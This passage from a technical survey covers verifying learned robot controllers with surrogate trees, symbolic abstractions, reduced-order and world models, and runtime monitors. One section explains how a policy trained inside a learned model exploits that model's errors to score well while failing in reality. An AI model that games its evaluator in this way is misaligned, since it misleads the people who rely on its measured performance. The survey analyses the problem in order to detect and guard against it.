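In reality, disagreements would cluster, as TaxiNet's mistakes would, because successive states are nearly the same. If they come in bursts of ten, a 99% agreement rate allows one burst per thousand decisions, and about 80% of 20-second runs contain none. But each burst lasts a second, during which a robot moving at 2 m/s travels 2 m, more than the 1.31 m limit.

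If the network accelerates where the tree would have braked, the robot enters states that the tree would not have reached, and the measured agreement rate may not apply there. VIPER collects most of its states by running trees, which makes sense if the tree will control the robot. Engineers who want the tree to describe the network instead have to compare the two in states that the network reaches.

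The most dangerous disagreements can be the rarest. If the robot spends only 0.5% of its time close enough to a wall to need its brakes, a tree that always brakes there could agree with the network on 99.5% of decisions even though the network never brakes. In an open aisle, the two could disagree constantly without danger. The useful bound is therefore on disagreement in the states where a wrong action could violate the specification, including any states missing from the recordings.

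A stand-in's agreement with the original on familiar data is also weak evidence that the two will agree on unfamiliar data. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) compared Transformers, the type of network behind language models, with simplified versions of them. The Transformers were trained on tasks such as completing computer code. The simplified versions matched the originals well on the kind of data used for training, but less well on tests that required the networks to generalise. The original and the simplified version each sometimes succeeded where the other failed.

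The same gap could appear with any surrogate that engineers fit to samples, although these weren't robots and the simplified networks weren't decision trees. The main safety concern is a surrogate that does better than the original network. Engineers would test or verify the surrogate, find that it copes with the new conditions, and then deploy the original network, which doesn't, in the warehouse.

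### Readable descriptions that hold for the network

A simple description of a network can be strictly true if it covers what the network might do rather than predicting exactly what it will do. Dathathri, Gao and Murray calculate such descriptions in *Inverse Abstraction of Neural Networks Using Symbolic Interpolation*. They start with an action, such as pushing a cart to the left, and work backwards through the layers of the network. At each layer they find a simple region that is certain to contain every input leading to that action. The region for the first layer is a condition on the sensor readings.

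One network that balances a pole on a cart was found to push left only when at least one of two inequalities holds. Each inequality sets a bound on a weighted sum of the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and rotation. A similar condition holds whenever the network pushes right. An engineer can tell which way the network will push when only one direction's condition holds, but not when both do.

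A proof can then cover both possibilities without using the network's formula. Dathathri and colleagues proved that if all four readings are within 0.1 of zero, the pole's speed of rotation will be within 0.5 after the next step. Calculating the conditions took several minutes, and the check then took about an eighth of a second. The proof applies to the network itself, unlike a proof about a VIPER tree. When the researchers tried to lower the limit from 0.5 to 0.3, the solver returned a counterexample.

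The property covers only one step, and the network was small. Computing time grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers but exponentially with the number of units per layer, so the method won't scale to networks with billions of parameters. *Fanoos* (Bayani and Mitsch, 2020) uses a related idea to answer questions about a learned controller, such as "when do you move at low speed?" In strict mode, its answers cover every situation that fits the question but may also include some that don't.

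### Rudin's case for readable models from the start

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued that people should use readable models for high-stakes decisions wherever possible, instead of trying to explain unreadable ones. Rudin argued that an explanation of an unreadable model can't be completely faithful, because if it were, it would do the same as the original, and nobody would need the original. If an explanation is right 90% of the time, its users can't tell which 10% of cases it gets wrong. Rudin also disputed the common belief that readable models must be less accurate, at least for data with meaningful features.

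Bastani and colleagues' results partly support this. A tree with three nodes balanced a pole perfectly, so a neural network would add nothing to that controller. They also cite earlier work suggesting that deep networks do well because they are easier to train, not because simpler models can't represent good solutions. The network was still useful during training, since an older method that learns a tree without a network to copy scored only 104 out of 200 on the pole after 200,000 attempts. Rudin's argument allows for training with a network, because it concerns the model people end up relying on.

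The first part of the argument is too strong if it covers every kind of explanation. Dathathri and colleagues' conditions are much simpler than the network and don't reproduce it, but what they state about it is always true, just as a sound abstraction of a robot leaves out detail without being wrong about the robot. An explanation can leave things out without misleading anyone, as long as it is clear what it leaves open.

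The second part of Rudin's advice is harder to apply to robots that work from images. Four meaningful measurements describe a pole on a cart, but a robot sorting crumpled clothes has to work from camera images. Even the simulated running robot, whose state was already available as numbers, needed 9,757 nodes. For camera-based robots, nobody has yet shown that a readable model performs as well as a large network. The advice still applies to the parts of a robot where a short rule is enough, such as deciding when to brake.

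### Joining learned skills with a readable plan

Engineers can also keep each skill as a neural network and make only the structure around the skills readable. In *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers*, Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues (2021) did this for a simulated version of the racing car from the hallway study. They note that decision trees and programs typically don't work well with laser scans, which were the car's only input.

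They built tracks from five kinds of segment: straight, left and right turns of 90 degrees, and left and right turns of 120 degrees. Each segment has an entry region and an exit region, which are ranges of position, heading and speed. They then had to prove two things:

- From anywhere in a segment's entry region, the car reaches the exit region without touching a wall.
- The exit region of every segment lies inside the entry region of every segment that could follow.

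Together these proofs show that the car is safe on any track made from the five segments, however long the track is. The proof for each turn covers a few seconds of driving, as in the hallway study, but each proof now starts where the previous one ends. Tony Hoare's method for proving properties of programs joins proofs about their parts in the same way. Straight segments can be any length, so the proof for those shows that the car keeps returning to a small set of states as it moves forward.

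Dividing the task also made the networks easier to train. Single networks with up to 256 neurons per layer never completed a lap of a full track. The team needed only two driving networks with 64 neurons per layer, one for each angle of right turn. They mirrored these for left turns and used the 90-degree network on the straights.

The car has no map, so other networks use the laser scan to classify the segment it is in. They sometimes get this wrong, especially when a corner is still out of range, so the proof for each segment must also cover these errors and what the wrong driving network would then do. The skills are therefore less separate than they appear in the plan. If engineers retrained the network for sharp turns, they might have to redo the proofs for gentle ones.

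The regions had to be very small. In a hallway 1.5 m wide, the entry region that the team's program found was 8 cm wide and 24 cm long, and it allowed only a single speed and about a third of a degree of variation in heading. The region was that long mostly because the car makes ten decisions a second and can travel up to 24 cm into a segment before it switches networks. The team enlarged the region slightly and divided it into 1,000 pieces for each turn. Each piece took an average of 6 to 12 hours of computing, depending on the turn, or about 36,500 hours in total for the four turns.

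These networks were not run on a real car. A real car could easily be half a degree off at a join, and the proof would then no longer apply, although the car might still get round the bend. The proof also uses the same kind of scanner model as the hallway study, where reflections missing from the model caused crashes.

*Verifiable Learned Behaviors via Motion Primitive Composition* (Benton, Solowjow and Akella, 2023) uses a similar structure but replaces the proofs with tests. Its building block is a motion primitive, a controller for one short movement. Each primitive has a rule for when the robot may start it and a region where the robot should be when it ends. A language model turns a person's instructions into a diagram of which primitive follows which. A run succeeds only if it finishes and the robot is in the right region at the end of every primitive.

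They tested this with a robot arm that scoops sand from one container into another. The arm succeeded in all 59 trials, each with the containers placed at random. By the same reasoning as for the warehouse robot's 300 test stops, they can be 95% confident that the arm succeeds at least 95% of the time with placements chosen in the same way.

This is weak evidence about learned skills, because the team had programmed the scooping motion by hand. The language model only helped the user choose where the arm should hold its camera before each scoop. The plan also just repeated a single primitive, so there was hardly anything in it to check.

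Statistical evidence differs from proof when engineers join skills together. If each of five skills is proved to work from its entry region, and each ends in the next skill's entry region, the whole sequence works. If tests show only that each skill fails at most 5% of the time, the sequence could fail up to 25% of the time. Each skill's tests would also have to start from the states in which the previous skill leaves the robot. Benton and colleagues avoid these problems by testing the complete behaviour, but a new plan then needs new tests.

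Some vision-language-action models produce subtasks in words, which are also a readable plan, but the plan doesn't specify where each subtask can safely begin and where it will end. A few ranges of position, heading and speed are enough to define the entry condition for a car taking a bend, but an entry condition for folding a shirt would have to cover all the ways a shirt can lie on a table.

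## Reduced-order models and learned world models

Engineers can simplify a robot's body as well as its controller. A humanoid with 23 joints needs 58 numbers to describe its state, made up of 23 joint angles, six numbers for the trunk's position and orientation, and a speed for each of these. A reduced-order model keeps only a few variables, such as the height and speed of the centre of mass. Alternatively, engineers can train a neural network to predict what the robot will do next, using as many variables as give the best fit.

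### Running as bouncing

When a person runs, the body sinks during the first half of each step and rises during the second, as if the leg were a spring. The spring-mass model takes this literally. It puts all the body's mass at one point, on top of a weightless springy leg. Between steps, the mass flies through the air like a thrown ball. While the foot is on the ground,

$$m\ddot r=mr\dot\theta^2-mg\cos\theta+k(r_0-r),\qquad r\ddot\theta+2\dot r\dot\theta=g\sin\theta.$$

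Here *r* is the length of the leg, θ its angle from vertical, *m* the mass, *g* the acceleration due to gravity, *k* the stiffness of the spring and *r*₀ its unloaded length. The left-hand equation describes motion along the leg, and the right-hand one describes the body's swing over the foot.

Modeling a legged robot as a mass on a spring lets an engineer check with a short calculation whether its motors are strong enough. If a 50 kg robot with a leg stiffness of 10,000 N/m hops on the spot and lands at 1 m/s, the leg shortens by 13.5 cm and the force on it peaks at about 1,350 N, or 2.75 times the robot's weight.

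The model has no trunk, knees or arms, yet it fits the running of humans, dogs, lizards and cockroaches well. It is also useful for understanding control. Qiao and Jindrich (2012), in *Task-Level Strategies for Human Sagittal-Plane Running Maneuvers*, found that people change speed mainly by placing the foot further forward or back, much as bouncing robots do.

In 1999 the biologist Robert Full and the engineer Daniel Koditschek called a model of this kind a template, meaning the simplest model that shows a particular behaviour. An anchor is a more detailed model, with joints and muscles or motors, that has the template's behaviour built into it. Full and Koditschek treated templates as hypotheses that measurements could refute. For example, the template for walking is a mass on a rigid leg, but a walking person's centre of mass departs noticeably from the path of that mass.

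Engineers can also use a template as a target. *Central pivot point control of a body-attached spring-mass runner* (2026) gives equations for a leg motor that cancels the effects of the leg's real spring and damper and produces the force the template specifies. The centre of mass then moves as the template predicts, at any constant trunk angle. In Lee's terms, this makes the template an engineering model. However, a template with simpler equations can be harder for the motor to reproduce. One version drops the gravity and rotation terms from the motion along the leg, so except in certain natural gaits, the motor must produce a sudden force at landing, before the real spring has taken any load.

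*Efficient, Responsive, and Robust Hopping on Deformable Terrain* (2023) lists interpretability among the benefits of controlling robots through reduced-order models. *Formal Connections between Template and Anchor Models via Approximate Simulation* (2019) uses approximate simulation, a one-way relative of approximate bisimulation, to formally connect the reduced model (the template) to the fuller model (the anchor).

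### Do learned gaits follow templates?

The evidence suggests that trained robots run like springs only when their bodies or training favour it. If they did so without being designed or trained to, engineers could predict their motion from the spring template and ignore the network.

*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Exploits Passive Body Dynamics for High-Performance Biped Robot Locomotion* (2026) applied the same learning method to two models of a biped. The model with joints that could yield passively learned to move softly and bend, while the model with purely motor-driven joints learned to move stiffly and take longer steps.

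In *Walking, Rolling, and Beyond* (2025), a robot with four slab-like legs learned a walk unlike the one its engineers had worked out from physics. Its inner legs mostly hovered for balance while its outer legs stepped. The robot learned to roll much as the equations predicted, but only after the engineers locked some joints at 90° and added a reward for spinning. With the joints free, it hopped like a frog or rocked on the spot, depending on the reward.

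Engineers can also train a robot to behave like a template. *Reduced-Order Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Demonstration-Free Humanoid Locomotion* (2025) first trained a simple spring-legged model to walk, then rewarded a simulated humanoid for matching its gait, which it did closely. *GaitSpan* (2026) rewarded a humanoid for bouncing like a spring, but a single spring from trunk to foot was too coarse to coordinate the leg. Separate springs for the whole leg, the upper leg and the lower leg worked better. This suggests that even a robot trained on a template may need a more complicated one than engineers would prefer.

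Lyu and Liu (2026), in *On the Emergence of Pendular Structure in Multi-Contact Locomotion*, worked out when a pendulum-like pattern should appear without anyone imposing it. In this pattern, the total force from the ground points straight at the centre of mass, so it doesn't make the body rotate. They computed the foot forces that minimised an objective function, without using a neural network. The more heavily the function penalised turning effects, the closer the best forces came to the pattern. For a simulated quadruped with all four feet down, at a moderate penalty, the pendulum equation explained about 95% of the variation in acceleration.

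The pattern failed in a trot, when only two diagonal feet are on the ground. To follow it, the force would have had to tilt 40.6° from vertical, but with the assumed friction the feet slip beyond 31°. The optimiser could cut the turning effect about seventyfold with four feet on the ground, but by less than half with two. Fast turns, leaps and recovery from a push also require the body to rotate, so the best forces for those tasks don't follow the pattern either.

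These results come from optimal control, so they are only a guide to what reinforcement learning will find. But they are a good reason not to trust a template for movements on which nobody has checked it. A robot may fit the pendulum model for hours of ordinary standing, then stop fitting it the first time somebody bumps the robot.

### Leaving variables out brings in the past

When no template fits, engineers can learn the robot's motion from data. *Symbolic Learning of Interpretable Reduced-Order Models for Jumping Quadruped Robots* (2025) looks for short equations in a few variables. More often, a neural network takes in the recent states and commands and predicts the next state. To predict further ahead, a program feeds each prediction back in as the next input, producing a rollout. Many world models also learn their own variables by compressing camera images into a list of numbers, which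 may not correspond to anything an engineer would recognise.

Robots can also learn to be easier to predict. In *Dynamics Aware Quadrupedal Locomotion via Intrinsic Dynamics Head*, Arora and Ratha (2026) rewarded a four-legged robot's policy when a second network could predict the robot's dynamics. Torque efficiency improved by 16.8% on the real robot. The reward makes the robot more predictable to a network, which may not help a person.

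Any model that leaves variables out, readable or not, faces a difficulty that Deng, Li and Hanna (2026), in *Abstract Sim2Real through Approximate Information States*, set out for the NAO, a small humanoid. A simple simulator might describe the robot by its position and velocity on the floor, which takes four numbers. A NAO that is standing steadily and one that is wobbling after a sharp turn can have the same four numbers but respond differently to the same command. The previous few states would show which is which. In symbols, for the simplified state *s* and the command *a*, the real robot generally has

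$$P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\ne P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t,s_{t-1},a_{t-1}).$$

The simple simulator uses only the present state and command, as on the left. Tuning its parameters can't fix this, because it needs information from the past.

A sound abstraction handles missing variables by allowing every outcome they could cause. Deng and colleagues instead used recordings from the real robot to train a network that corrects the simulator using a running summary of the past. They then trained policies in the corrected simulator and ran them on the NAO. In a maze, these policies reached the goal in 73% of runs, compared with 27% for policies from the uncorrected simulator and 53% for an earlier correction method that also used history. For kicking a ball into a goal, the success rates were 56%, 7% and 37%, in the same order.

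The corrected simulator still describes the robot with variables that a person can read, but a neural network now determines how they change. It predicts what is likely to happen rather than covering everything that could, so it may give better policies than a sound model but provides no proof. Deng and colleagues add that history may not be enough to correct a simulator that leaves out too much.

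### Neural reduced dynamics

In *Learning the Right Abstraction*, Zhang and Negrut (2026) take a similar middle course, in which engineers choose the variables and a network learns the equations. They wanted a substitute for Project Chrono, a very detailed physics simulator, because reinforcement learning needs millions of steps and Chrono can be slow. It runs one of their scenes, a tracked vehicle with an arm, at about a quarter of real-time speed.

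The reduced model of the HMMWV, a military off-road vehicle, has 15 variables. Seven describe the motion and tilt of the body, and the other eight are the load on each tyre and the speed of each wheel. The model omits position and heading because the vehicle responds in the same way wherever it is, and a program can work both out from the speeds. The wheels matter because they slip by about 25% on soft soil. Without the eight tyre and wheel variables, the error of a long prediction on soil grew by about half. A network with 6.4 million parameters predicts how the variables change over each hundredth of a second. An engineer can read the network's inputs and outputs, but not the law that connects them.

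Zhang and Negrut put such a model through three tests:

1. **One-step prediction:** given a recorded history, how close is the next state to the recorded one?
2. **Long rollout:** if the model runs on its own predictions for several seconds, how far does it drift from the recording?
3. **Transfer:** does a policy trained entirely inside the model still work in Chrono?

A model that predicts one step accurately can still be inaccurate over many steps. The HMMWV's network receives a label for the type of ground, rigid or soft. Removing the label barely changed the one-step error, but it raised the error after ten seconds on rigid ground from 3.7% to 8.3% of the distance travelled. Small errors build up because each prediction starts from the last one. If every step adds 1 mm of error and enlarges the existing error by 1%, the total after 300 steps is 1.9 m, compared with 30 cm if the existing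 error were not enlarged.

All three models passed the transfer test:

| Task | Variables in the network | Result in Chrono |
|---|---|---|
| HMMWV following a path | 15 | Median error of 16 cm on flat rigid ground, 18 cm on soft soil and 15 cm on bumps |
| Tracked vehicle driving to a goal | 3 | 100 of 100 goals, to within 75 cm |
| Arm reaching for a point | 8 | 97 of 100 goals, to within 5 cm |

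The tracked vehicle has more than 150 degrees of freedom in Chrono, so reducing it to three variables is a drastic simplification. The task also allowed a large error, since the vehicle only had to come within 75 cm of the goal. It stopped as soon as it did, typically 69 cm away.

The HMMWV results show more clearly what happens when a model omits something important. A policy trained only on a rigid-ground model had a median error of 85 cm on soft soil, nearly five times that of the policy trained for both rigid ground and soft soil. None of the training data included the bumpy ground. The arm made no unwanted contact, but a hand-written geometric check discarded unsafe commands during both training and testing, so this result can't be attributed to the network alone.

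Zhang and Negrut report that their neural networks simulate up to 58,400 times as much motion per second as Chrono. The comparison overstates the networks' advantage because it sets thousands of copies on a graphics processor against a single Chrono process, but they are still fast enough to train the tracked vehicle's policy in about ten minutes. Zhang and Negrut didn't test any of the policies on hardware.

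### How a policy exploits a model's errors

Zhang and Negrut insist on the transfer test because a policy can score well inside a model by exploiting the model's errors, even when the model is very accurate on average.

Suppose the warehouse robot's engineers train a network to predict how it brakes. The real brakes slow the robot at 2 m/s², and the network is almost exactly right for ordinary driving. But when the controller pulses the brakes rapidly, which happens in only one recorded moment in 10,000, the network predicts 4 m/s². That mistake adds 0.0002 m/s² to the average error, so the engineers don't notice it.

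The engineers then train a policy inside this model and reward it for reaching the wall quickly without hitting it. In the model, policies that pulse the brakes can brake later, so they score higher. Training therefore produces a policy that pulses the brakes at every stop, although the recordings contain almost no pulsing. It drives at 2 m/s until it is half a metre from the wall, because the model predicts that it can just stop in that distance. The real robot needs a metre, so it hits the wall at 1.4 m/s.

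Training keeps whatever scores well, so this can happen even if no policy detects the error. More recordings of ordinary driving wouldn't help much, since they would contain just as little pulsing.

The argument doesn't depend on brakes. Let *J*(π) be the score that a policy π would really get, and let the model give it *J*(π) + *e*(π), where *e* is the model's error. Suppose that for any policy chosen in advance, this error is zero on average. Call the truly best policy π\*, and the one with the highest score in the model π̂. Since π̂ scores at least as high as π\* in the model,

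$$e(\hat\pi)-e(\pi^*)\ge J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\ge 0.$$

The choice of π\* doesn't depend on the model, so *e*(π\*) is zero on average. The average error for π̂ is therefore at least as large as the performance lost by choosing it over π\*. So even if the model's error averages zero for each policy, the model still tends to overrate the one that training selects. The effect grows with the number of candidates. If 1,000 policies are equally good and the model's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point, the selected policy's score will be about 3.2 points too high on average.

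A bound that holds for every policy doesn't have this weakness, because it also holds for the winning policy. A sound model gives such a bound for safety, and simulation-gap functions aim to give one by bounding the error in every state and for every command. An average over recorded driving doesn't give a bound of this kind.

Readable models are just as open to exploitation. Deng and colleagues trained policies in a simulator that treats a four-legged robot as a moving point. Because a point can take corners arbitrarily tightly, the policies learned to do so, and the simulated robot with legs ran into the walls. But an engineer who reads that the robot is modeled as a point can guess that corners will cause trouble, whereas a network's worst error could be anywhere.

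Earlier researchers limited the problem by keeping rollouts short and starting each one from a real state. Zhang and Negrut instead train over whole episodes and rely on Chrono to expose any policy that has exploited the network. This check works for the policy they test, but a retrained policy must be checked again. If a team trains 50 policies and keeps the one that does best in Chrono, it also starts to select for policies that exploit Chrono's errors. The highway study found that detailed simulators have such errors too.

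### Models that come with an error bound

In *Reduced-Order Models* (Ghosh, 2026), independent researcher Rajat Ghosh argues that classical reduced-order models often came with a certificate, a bound on a prediction's error that engineers could calculate before relying on the prediction. He says that no accepted method provides the same for neural models.

The main example is cooling a data centre. A program compressed readings from about 100 temperature sensors into ten or fewer numbers and predicted how those numbers would change under each setting of the cooling units. The error bound was a few per cent for conditions within the range of the recordings. Outside that range it grew to about 10%, and after some tens of seconds the controller was not supposed to rely on the predictions at all. Ghosh would allow a model to control a critical system only if, for every action it proposes, it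 either predicts the result within a certified tolerance or signals that it can't.

Conformal prediction gives a probabilistic bound on a neural model's prediction error, but the bound assumes that new data resemble the data used to calibrate it. Training a policy against the model changes which states and actions the model has to predict, so the bound is least reliable for the trained policy, which is what engineers most need to verify.

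Ghosh acknowledges that the older method assumed temperature patterns combine linearly, needed its constants measured again in each building, and made predictions that were good for less than a minute. It is also a poor guide to what to expect with robots, because air in a room warms gradually, whereas a foot landing or a gripper closing changes the forces abruptly. The spring-mass template has no such certificate either.

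A certificate does not make a model readable, either. Each of the ten numbers in the cooling model is the strength of a temperature pattern that a program extracted from data, and an engineer might have no name for that pattern. Ghosh's most practical suggestion is to generate actions with a learned model and filter them with a certified reduced model, which is close to the Simplex architecture.

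### World models as test tracks

Developers now use world models to test policies as well as train them. The model generates video of the road, the policy responds, and the model generates what happens next. In *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026) object that this reverses the usual relationship, in which engineers test an untrusted policy in a validated simulator.

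The data make matters worse. Driving models learn mostly from recordings of people, who seldom steer towards a barrier. A policy under test might do exactly that, and the model then has little to go on. Oefinger and colleagues call this the action-coverage gap. They propose five levels of evidence, each of which requires the ones before it:

- **L0:** The video looks realistic.
- **L1:** Different commands lead to correspondingly different videos.
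- **L2:** The developers state the conditions and the length of run for which the model's responses are valid, and the system refuses to give a verdict outside them.
- **L3:** Engineers can tell whether the policy or the world model caused a failure.
- **L4:** Within the stated conditions, good results in the model predict good results in reality.

They tried parts of the first three levels on two driving models, Vista and Epona, using 400 clips:

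| Measure | Vista (2024) | Epona (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference from real video (lower is better) | 151.3 | 159.4 |
| Videos that showed the commanded manoeuvre | 33% | 54% |
| Average distance from the commanded path | 4.56 m | 2.35 m |
| Longest run with an average error under 1.8 m | 1.6 s | 3.2 s |

Vista's videos looked slightly more realistic but followed commands much less well. Two models can't establish a general rule, but they show that realistic video doesn't guarantee a realistic response. The time limits are also very short. A car travelling at 15 m/s and braking at 5 m/s² takes three seconds to stop, and by then Vista's car would on average be more than half a lane from where it should be.

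Neither model has evidence for L4. Oefinger and colleagues cite WorldGym, a world model for robot arms in which the ranking of policies correlated with their real results. That is encouraging for comparing policies that developers trained outside the model. The correlation could break down once developers choose policies for their scores in the model, because this would favor policies whose scores are inflated by the model's errors.

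### The dispute over auditable world models

In 2024 David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed guaranteed safe AI, a framework for AI systems in general. It has a world model that describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification in that model. People should be able to audit all of this, including the world model. The proof covers every run the model allows, so a policy can't pass by finding the few cases where an average is wrong. Anyone who doubts an assumption can also point to it.

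Critics doubt that anyone can write such a model for an open environment. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, argues that methods that need an explicit model fail in open-ended settings, where guarantees are needed most. In 2017, Seshia, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, raised a similar worry about city traffic.

The best reply is that the model doesn't have to describe everything. The highway proof, for example, needs no theory of how people drive, because it allows for anything the car in front could do. But this reply works only for harms that somebody has listed and can write as a formula.

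Delgrange proposes that the robot learn its world model and measure the abstraction error, which is how far the model's behaviour departs from that of the real surroundings. For example, a delivery robot trained mostly in the main corridor of a warehouse finds a shortcut it has rarely used. The learned model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but the robot has never encountered the forklifts there. If the robot's software records where the error has been measured, it can mark the shortcut as uncertified and keep the robot out.

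This directly addresses the problem of exploitation, but it depends on measuring abstraction error. Delgrange acknowledges that current estimates are conservative and often assume that the robot's data stay the same, which they don't if its policy keeps changing. One remedy is to accept a new policy only if it does better in every model consistent with the data so far. Existing versions need a lot of data and don't scale to general environments. Delgrange's paper is a research agenda, so it has no experiment showing that the parts work together.

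Both approaches have produced proofs of limited scope. The highway proof uses a model that people can read, but it covers only one kind of harm. The proofs about vision-based controllers rely on learned models and hold only for images that a network generates. Neither approach has bounded the difference between its model and an open environment.

Delgrange also suggests a way to get readable models without writing them all by hand. When the robot meets something new, such as a blocked corridor, a language model would write a short program describing the situation in a language a model checker can process. The checker would look for violations and inconsistencies, and the language model would revise the program. Engineers could then read the program and object to it, which they can't do with 6.4 million parameters. They would still have to notice anything the program left out, such as the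 forklifts.

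## Checking the model during operation and against other evidence

A robot that matches its model when engineers test it may stop matching it later, after its brakes wear or somebody polishes the floor. Engineers can keep comparing the robot with its model while it works. They can also check a proof against simulations and physical trials, because one method may expose a problem that another missed.

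### Three different alarms

Software that watches a working robot can raise an alarm because the robot has broken its specification, because it has left the conditions its engineers designed it for, or because its model no longer describes it. For the warehouse robot, with a model of its brakes and floor, each of these can happen without the other two:

| Event | Specification broken | Outside design conditions | Model wrong |
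|---|---|---|---|
| The network brakes late on a dry floor and the robot hits the wall | Yes | No | No |
| The robot strays into a yard whose surface grips as well as the warehouse floor | No | Yes | No |
| Worn brakes deliver half the assumed deceleration in an open aisle | No | No | Yes |

In the car industry, a vehicle's operational design domain is the set of conditions it is designed for, which can include the weather, the time of day and the type of road. Leahy and colleagues want a similar notion for robots in places like homes, where conditions vary in other ways.

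A program can check the specification while the robot runs by evaluating a formula. Engineers often use out-of-distribution detection to notice unfamiliar conditions, measuring how much the current sensor data differ from the training data. Leahy and colleagues point out that neither method is designed to show that a model has stopped fitting. If the robot's brakes wear out in an open aisle, both methods may miss the problem because the robot hasn't hit anything and its camera images look the same. A new poster might set off the detector even though the brakes and floor are unchanged.

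They also want a robot to tell whether it has left its permitted conditions or its model describes those conditions wrongly. Suppose the warehouse robot may drive on any floor in the building, and somebody polishes one aisle. Sending the robot back to a permitted area won't help, because it is already in one. The engineers have to correct the model or the list of permitted floors.

*Can Predicted Dynamics Exist in the Physical World?* (Or, 2026) makes a related distinction for movements that a robot is about to carry out. Such a movement may conflict with a learned model of how things move, or it may only differ from recorded movements, and a single combined score does not show which of these happened. In a block-pushing task with artificially disturbed data, scoring movements only by their disagreement with the model ranked a disturbed movement above a normal one 98.2% of the time, compared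 with 95.7% when the score was the largest of several measures.

### Comparing each movement with the model

A model monitor is a direct check on whether the model still fits. Suppose the warehouse model allows the brakes to deliver anything from 1.5 to 2 m/s², and the robot starts braking at 2 m/s on a wet floor where it can manage only 1 m/s². The monitor works as follows:

1. It calculates every next state the model permits. After a tenth of a second, the speed should be between 1.80 and 1.85 m/s.
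2. It widens this range by the largest possible sensor error. If that is 0.02 m/s, the range becomes 1.78 to 1.87 m/s.
3. It reads the sensor. The true speed is 1.90 m/s, so the reading is at least 1.88 m/s and falls outside the range.
4. It reports that the proof no longer applies, and the robot switches to a fallback.

With a sensor error of up to 0.05 m/s, the reading might fall inside the widened range. The monitor would be certain to detect the problem after 0.3 s of braking, but by then the robot would have travelled more than half a metre.

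The monitor can test only the parts of the model that the robot is using. A robot moving at a steady speed provides no evidence about its brakes, so the monitor may not detect a wet floor until the robot fails to stop as expected. This model permits the robot to accelerate when it is just over 1.68 m from the wall. If it does so on the wet floor, it can't stop in time, and an alarm during braking comes too late. A brief brake test at the start of each aisle would give earlier warning.

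The sensor can also fail along with the brakes. If the wheels slip, they turn more slowly than the robot moves. A wheel sensor might then read 1.83 m/s, which the model permits, while the robot is moving at 1.90 m/s. Measuring the distance to the wall would avoid this particular error.

A fixed error limit is not enough when the outcome depends on chance. In *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models*, Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent moving along a row of squares in the wind. In the model, each move has a 65% to 85% chance of going the intended way, and otherwise the agent slips the other way. In the real wind, the chance is 95% for moves to the right and 55% for moves to the left. No single move can reveal this mismatch, because the model permits both outcomes.

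Another problem is that repeating an ordinary statistical test makes a false alarm more likely. If each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm, errors are independent, and the check runs ten times a second, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten seconds is 63%.

Kurečka and colleagues solve this by treating the monitor as a gambler who bets against the model. It starts with one unit of money and stakes everything on each move. In their example, a successful move to the right multiplies the money by 1.1 and a slip multiplies it by 0.4. Even at the highest success rate the model permits, the average multiplier is

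$$0.85\times1.1+0.15\times0.4=0.995.$$

The gambler therefore can't expect to profit if the model is right. In that case, by a theorem called Ville's inequality, the money has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units, however long the run lasts, so an alarm set at 20 units has at most that chance of ever going off falsely. In the real wind, the money would typically reach 20 units after about 67 moves to the right.

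That delay may be acceptable for a gradual change in the surroundings, but not for sudden brake failure. In tests on 925 monitoring problems, a version of the monitor that learns how to bet detected wrong models faster than earlier monitors. Kurečka and colleagues recommend giving the model a range of probabilities, because a single value estimated from limited data is almost certainly slightly wrong, and a monitor could raise an alarm over that harmless error.

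### A proof and a monitor for Autoware

*Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (Ishii, 2026) applies this combination to Autoware, an open-source system for self-driving cars. The controller is conventional, with one part that steers towards a point ahead on the planned path and another that corrects the speed. But the proof, like a control envelope, does not specify how the controller chooses its commands, so the same approach could apply to a neural network.

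Ishii adapted an existing model of a ground robot. The model describes only where the next target point is relative to the car, how sharply the car is turning, and its speed and acceleration. Instead of using Autoware's control rules, it allows any turn and acceleration that meet certain conditions. For example, the car's curve must pass close to the target, and the car must have enough distance left to reach the target speed.

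Ishii used KeYmaera X to prove that a car meeting these conditions stays within a narrow band around the curve to the target, and that its speed is in the permitted range whenever it is at the target. A second theorem shows that some series of commands will get a car to the target if the car is moving forward and the target is ahead of it.

Ishii then recorded Autoware driving simulated routes in the Shinjuku district of Tokyo and checked the recordings against the conditions. One simulator used simple equations of motion and the other, AWSIM, used a more detailed physics engine. The best settings included a tolerance of 20 cm in position and 0.8 m/s in speed, which gave these results for short stretches of driving:

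| Simulator | Started outside the model's conditions | Monitor fired later | Met every condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 9.4% | 6.8% | 83.9% |
| AWSIM | 11.2% | 11.5% | 77.3% |

The proof therefore applied to about five-sixths of the stretches in the simple simulator and just over three-quarters in AWSIM. With a position tolerance of 5 cm, the monitor raised an alarm in 27% of the stretches in the simple simulator and 44% in AWSIM. Some alarms came from accelerations of up to 2.5 m/s², above the model's limit of 1.5 m/s².

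No stretch that met every condition missed its target, at any setting. This is a useful test result, but the second theorem doesn't guarantee it, because the theorem shows only that suitable commands exist, not that Autoware will choose them. The stretches also overlapped, so they aren't thousands of independent tests. The analysis left out 7 of the 163 routes in the simple simulator and 19 in AWSIM, because planning or control failures left no recordings.

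The monitor checks the commands and the car's position, but it doesn't compare each movement with the equations of motion. An alarm therefore doesn't show whether the controller or the car has departed from the model. Ishii ran the checks after the drives had ended, so the study didn't test a fallback. The theorems cover reaching points on a path, and avoiding other cars would need a separate proof.

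### Failure detectors for learned policies

Nobody has a short set of equations for a learned policy that puts a pot on a stove. Failure detectors for such policies usually learn what successful runs look like and raise an alarm when a run departs from them. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026), for example, uses successful runs to set the alarm threshold. Manganaris and colleagues call this monitoring with an implicit specification, because nobody has written down exactly what counts as an error.

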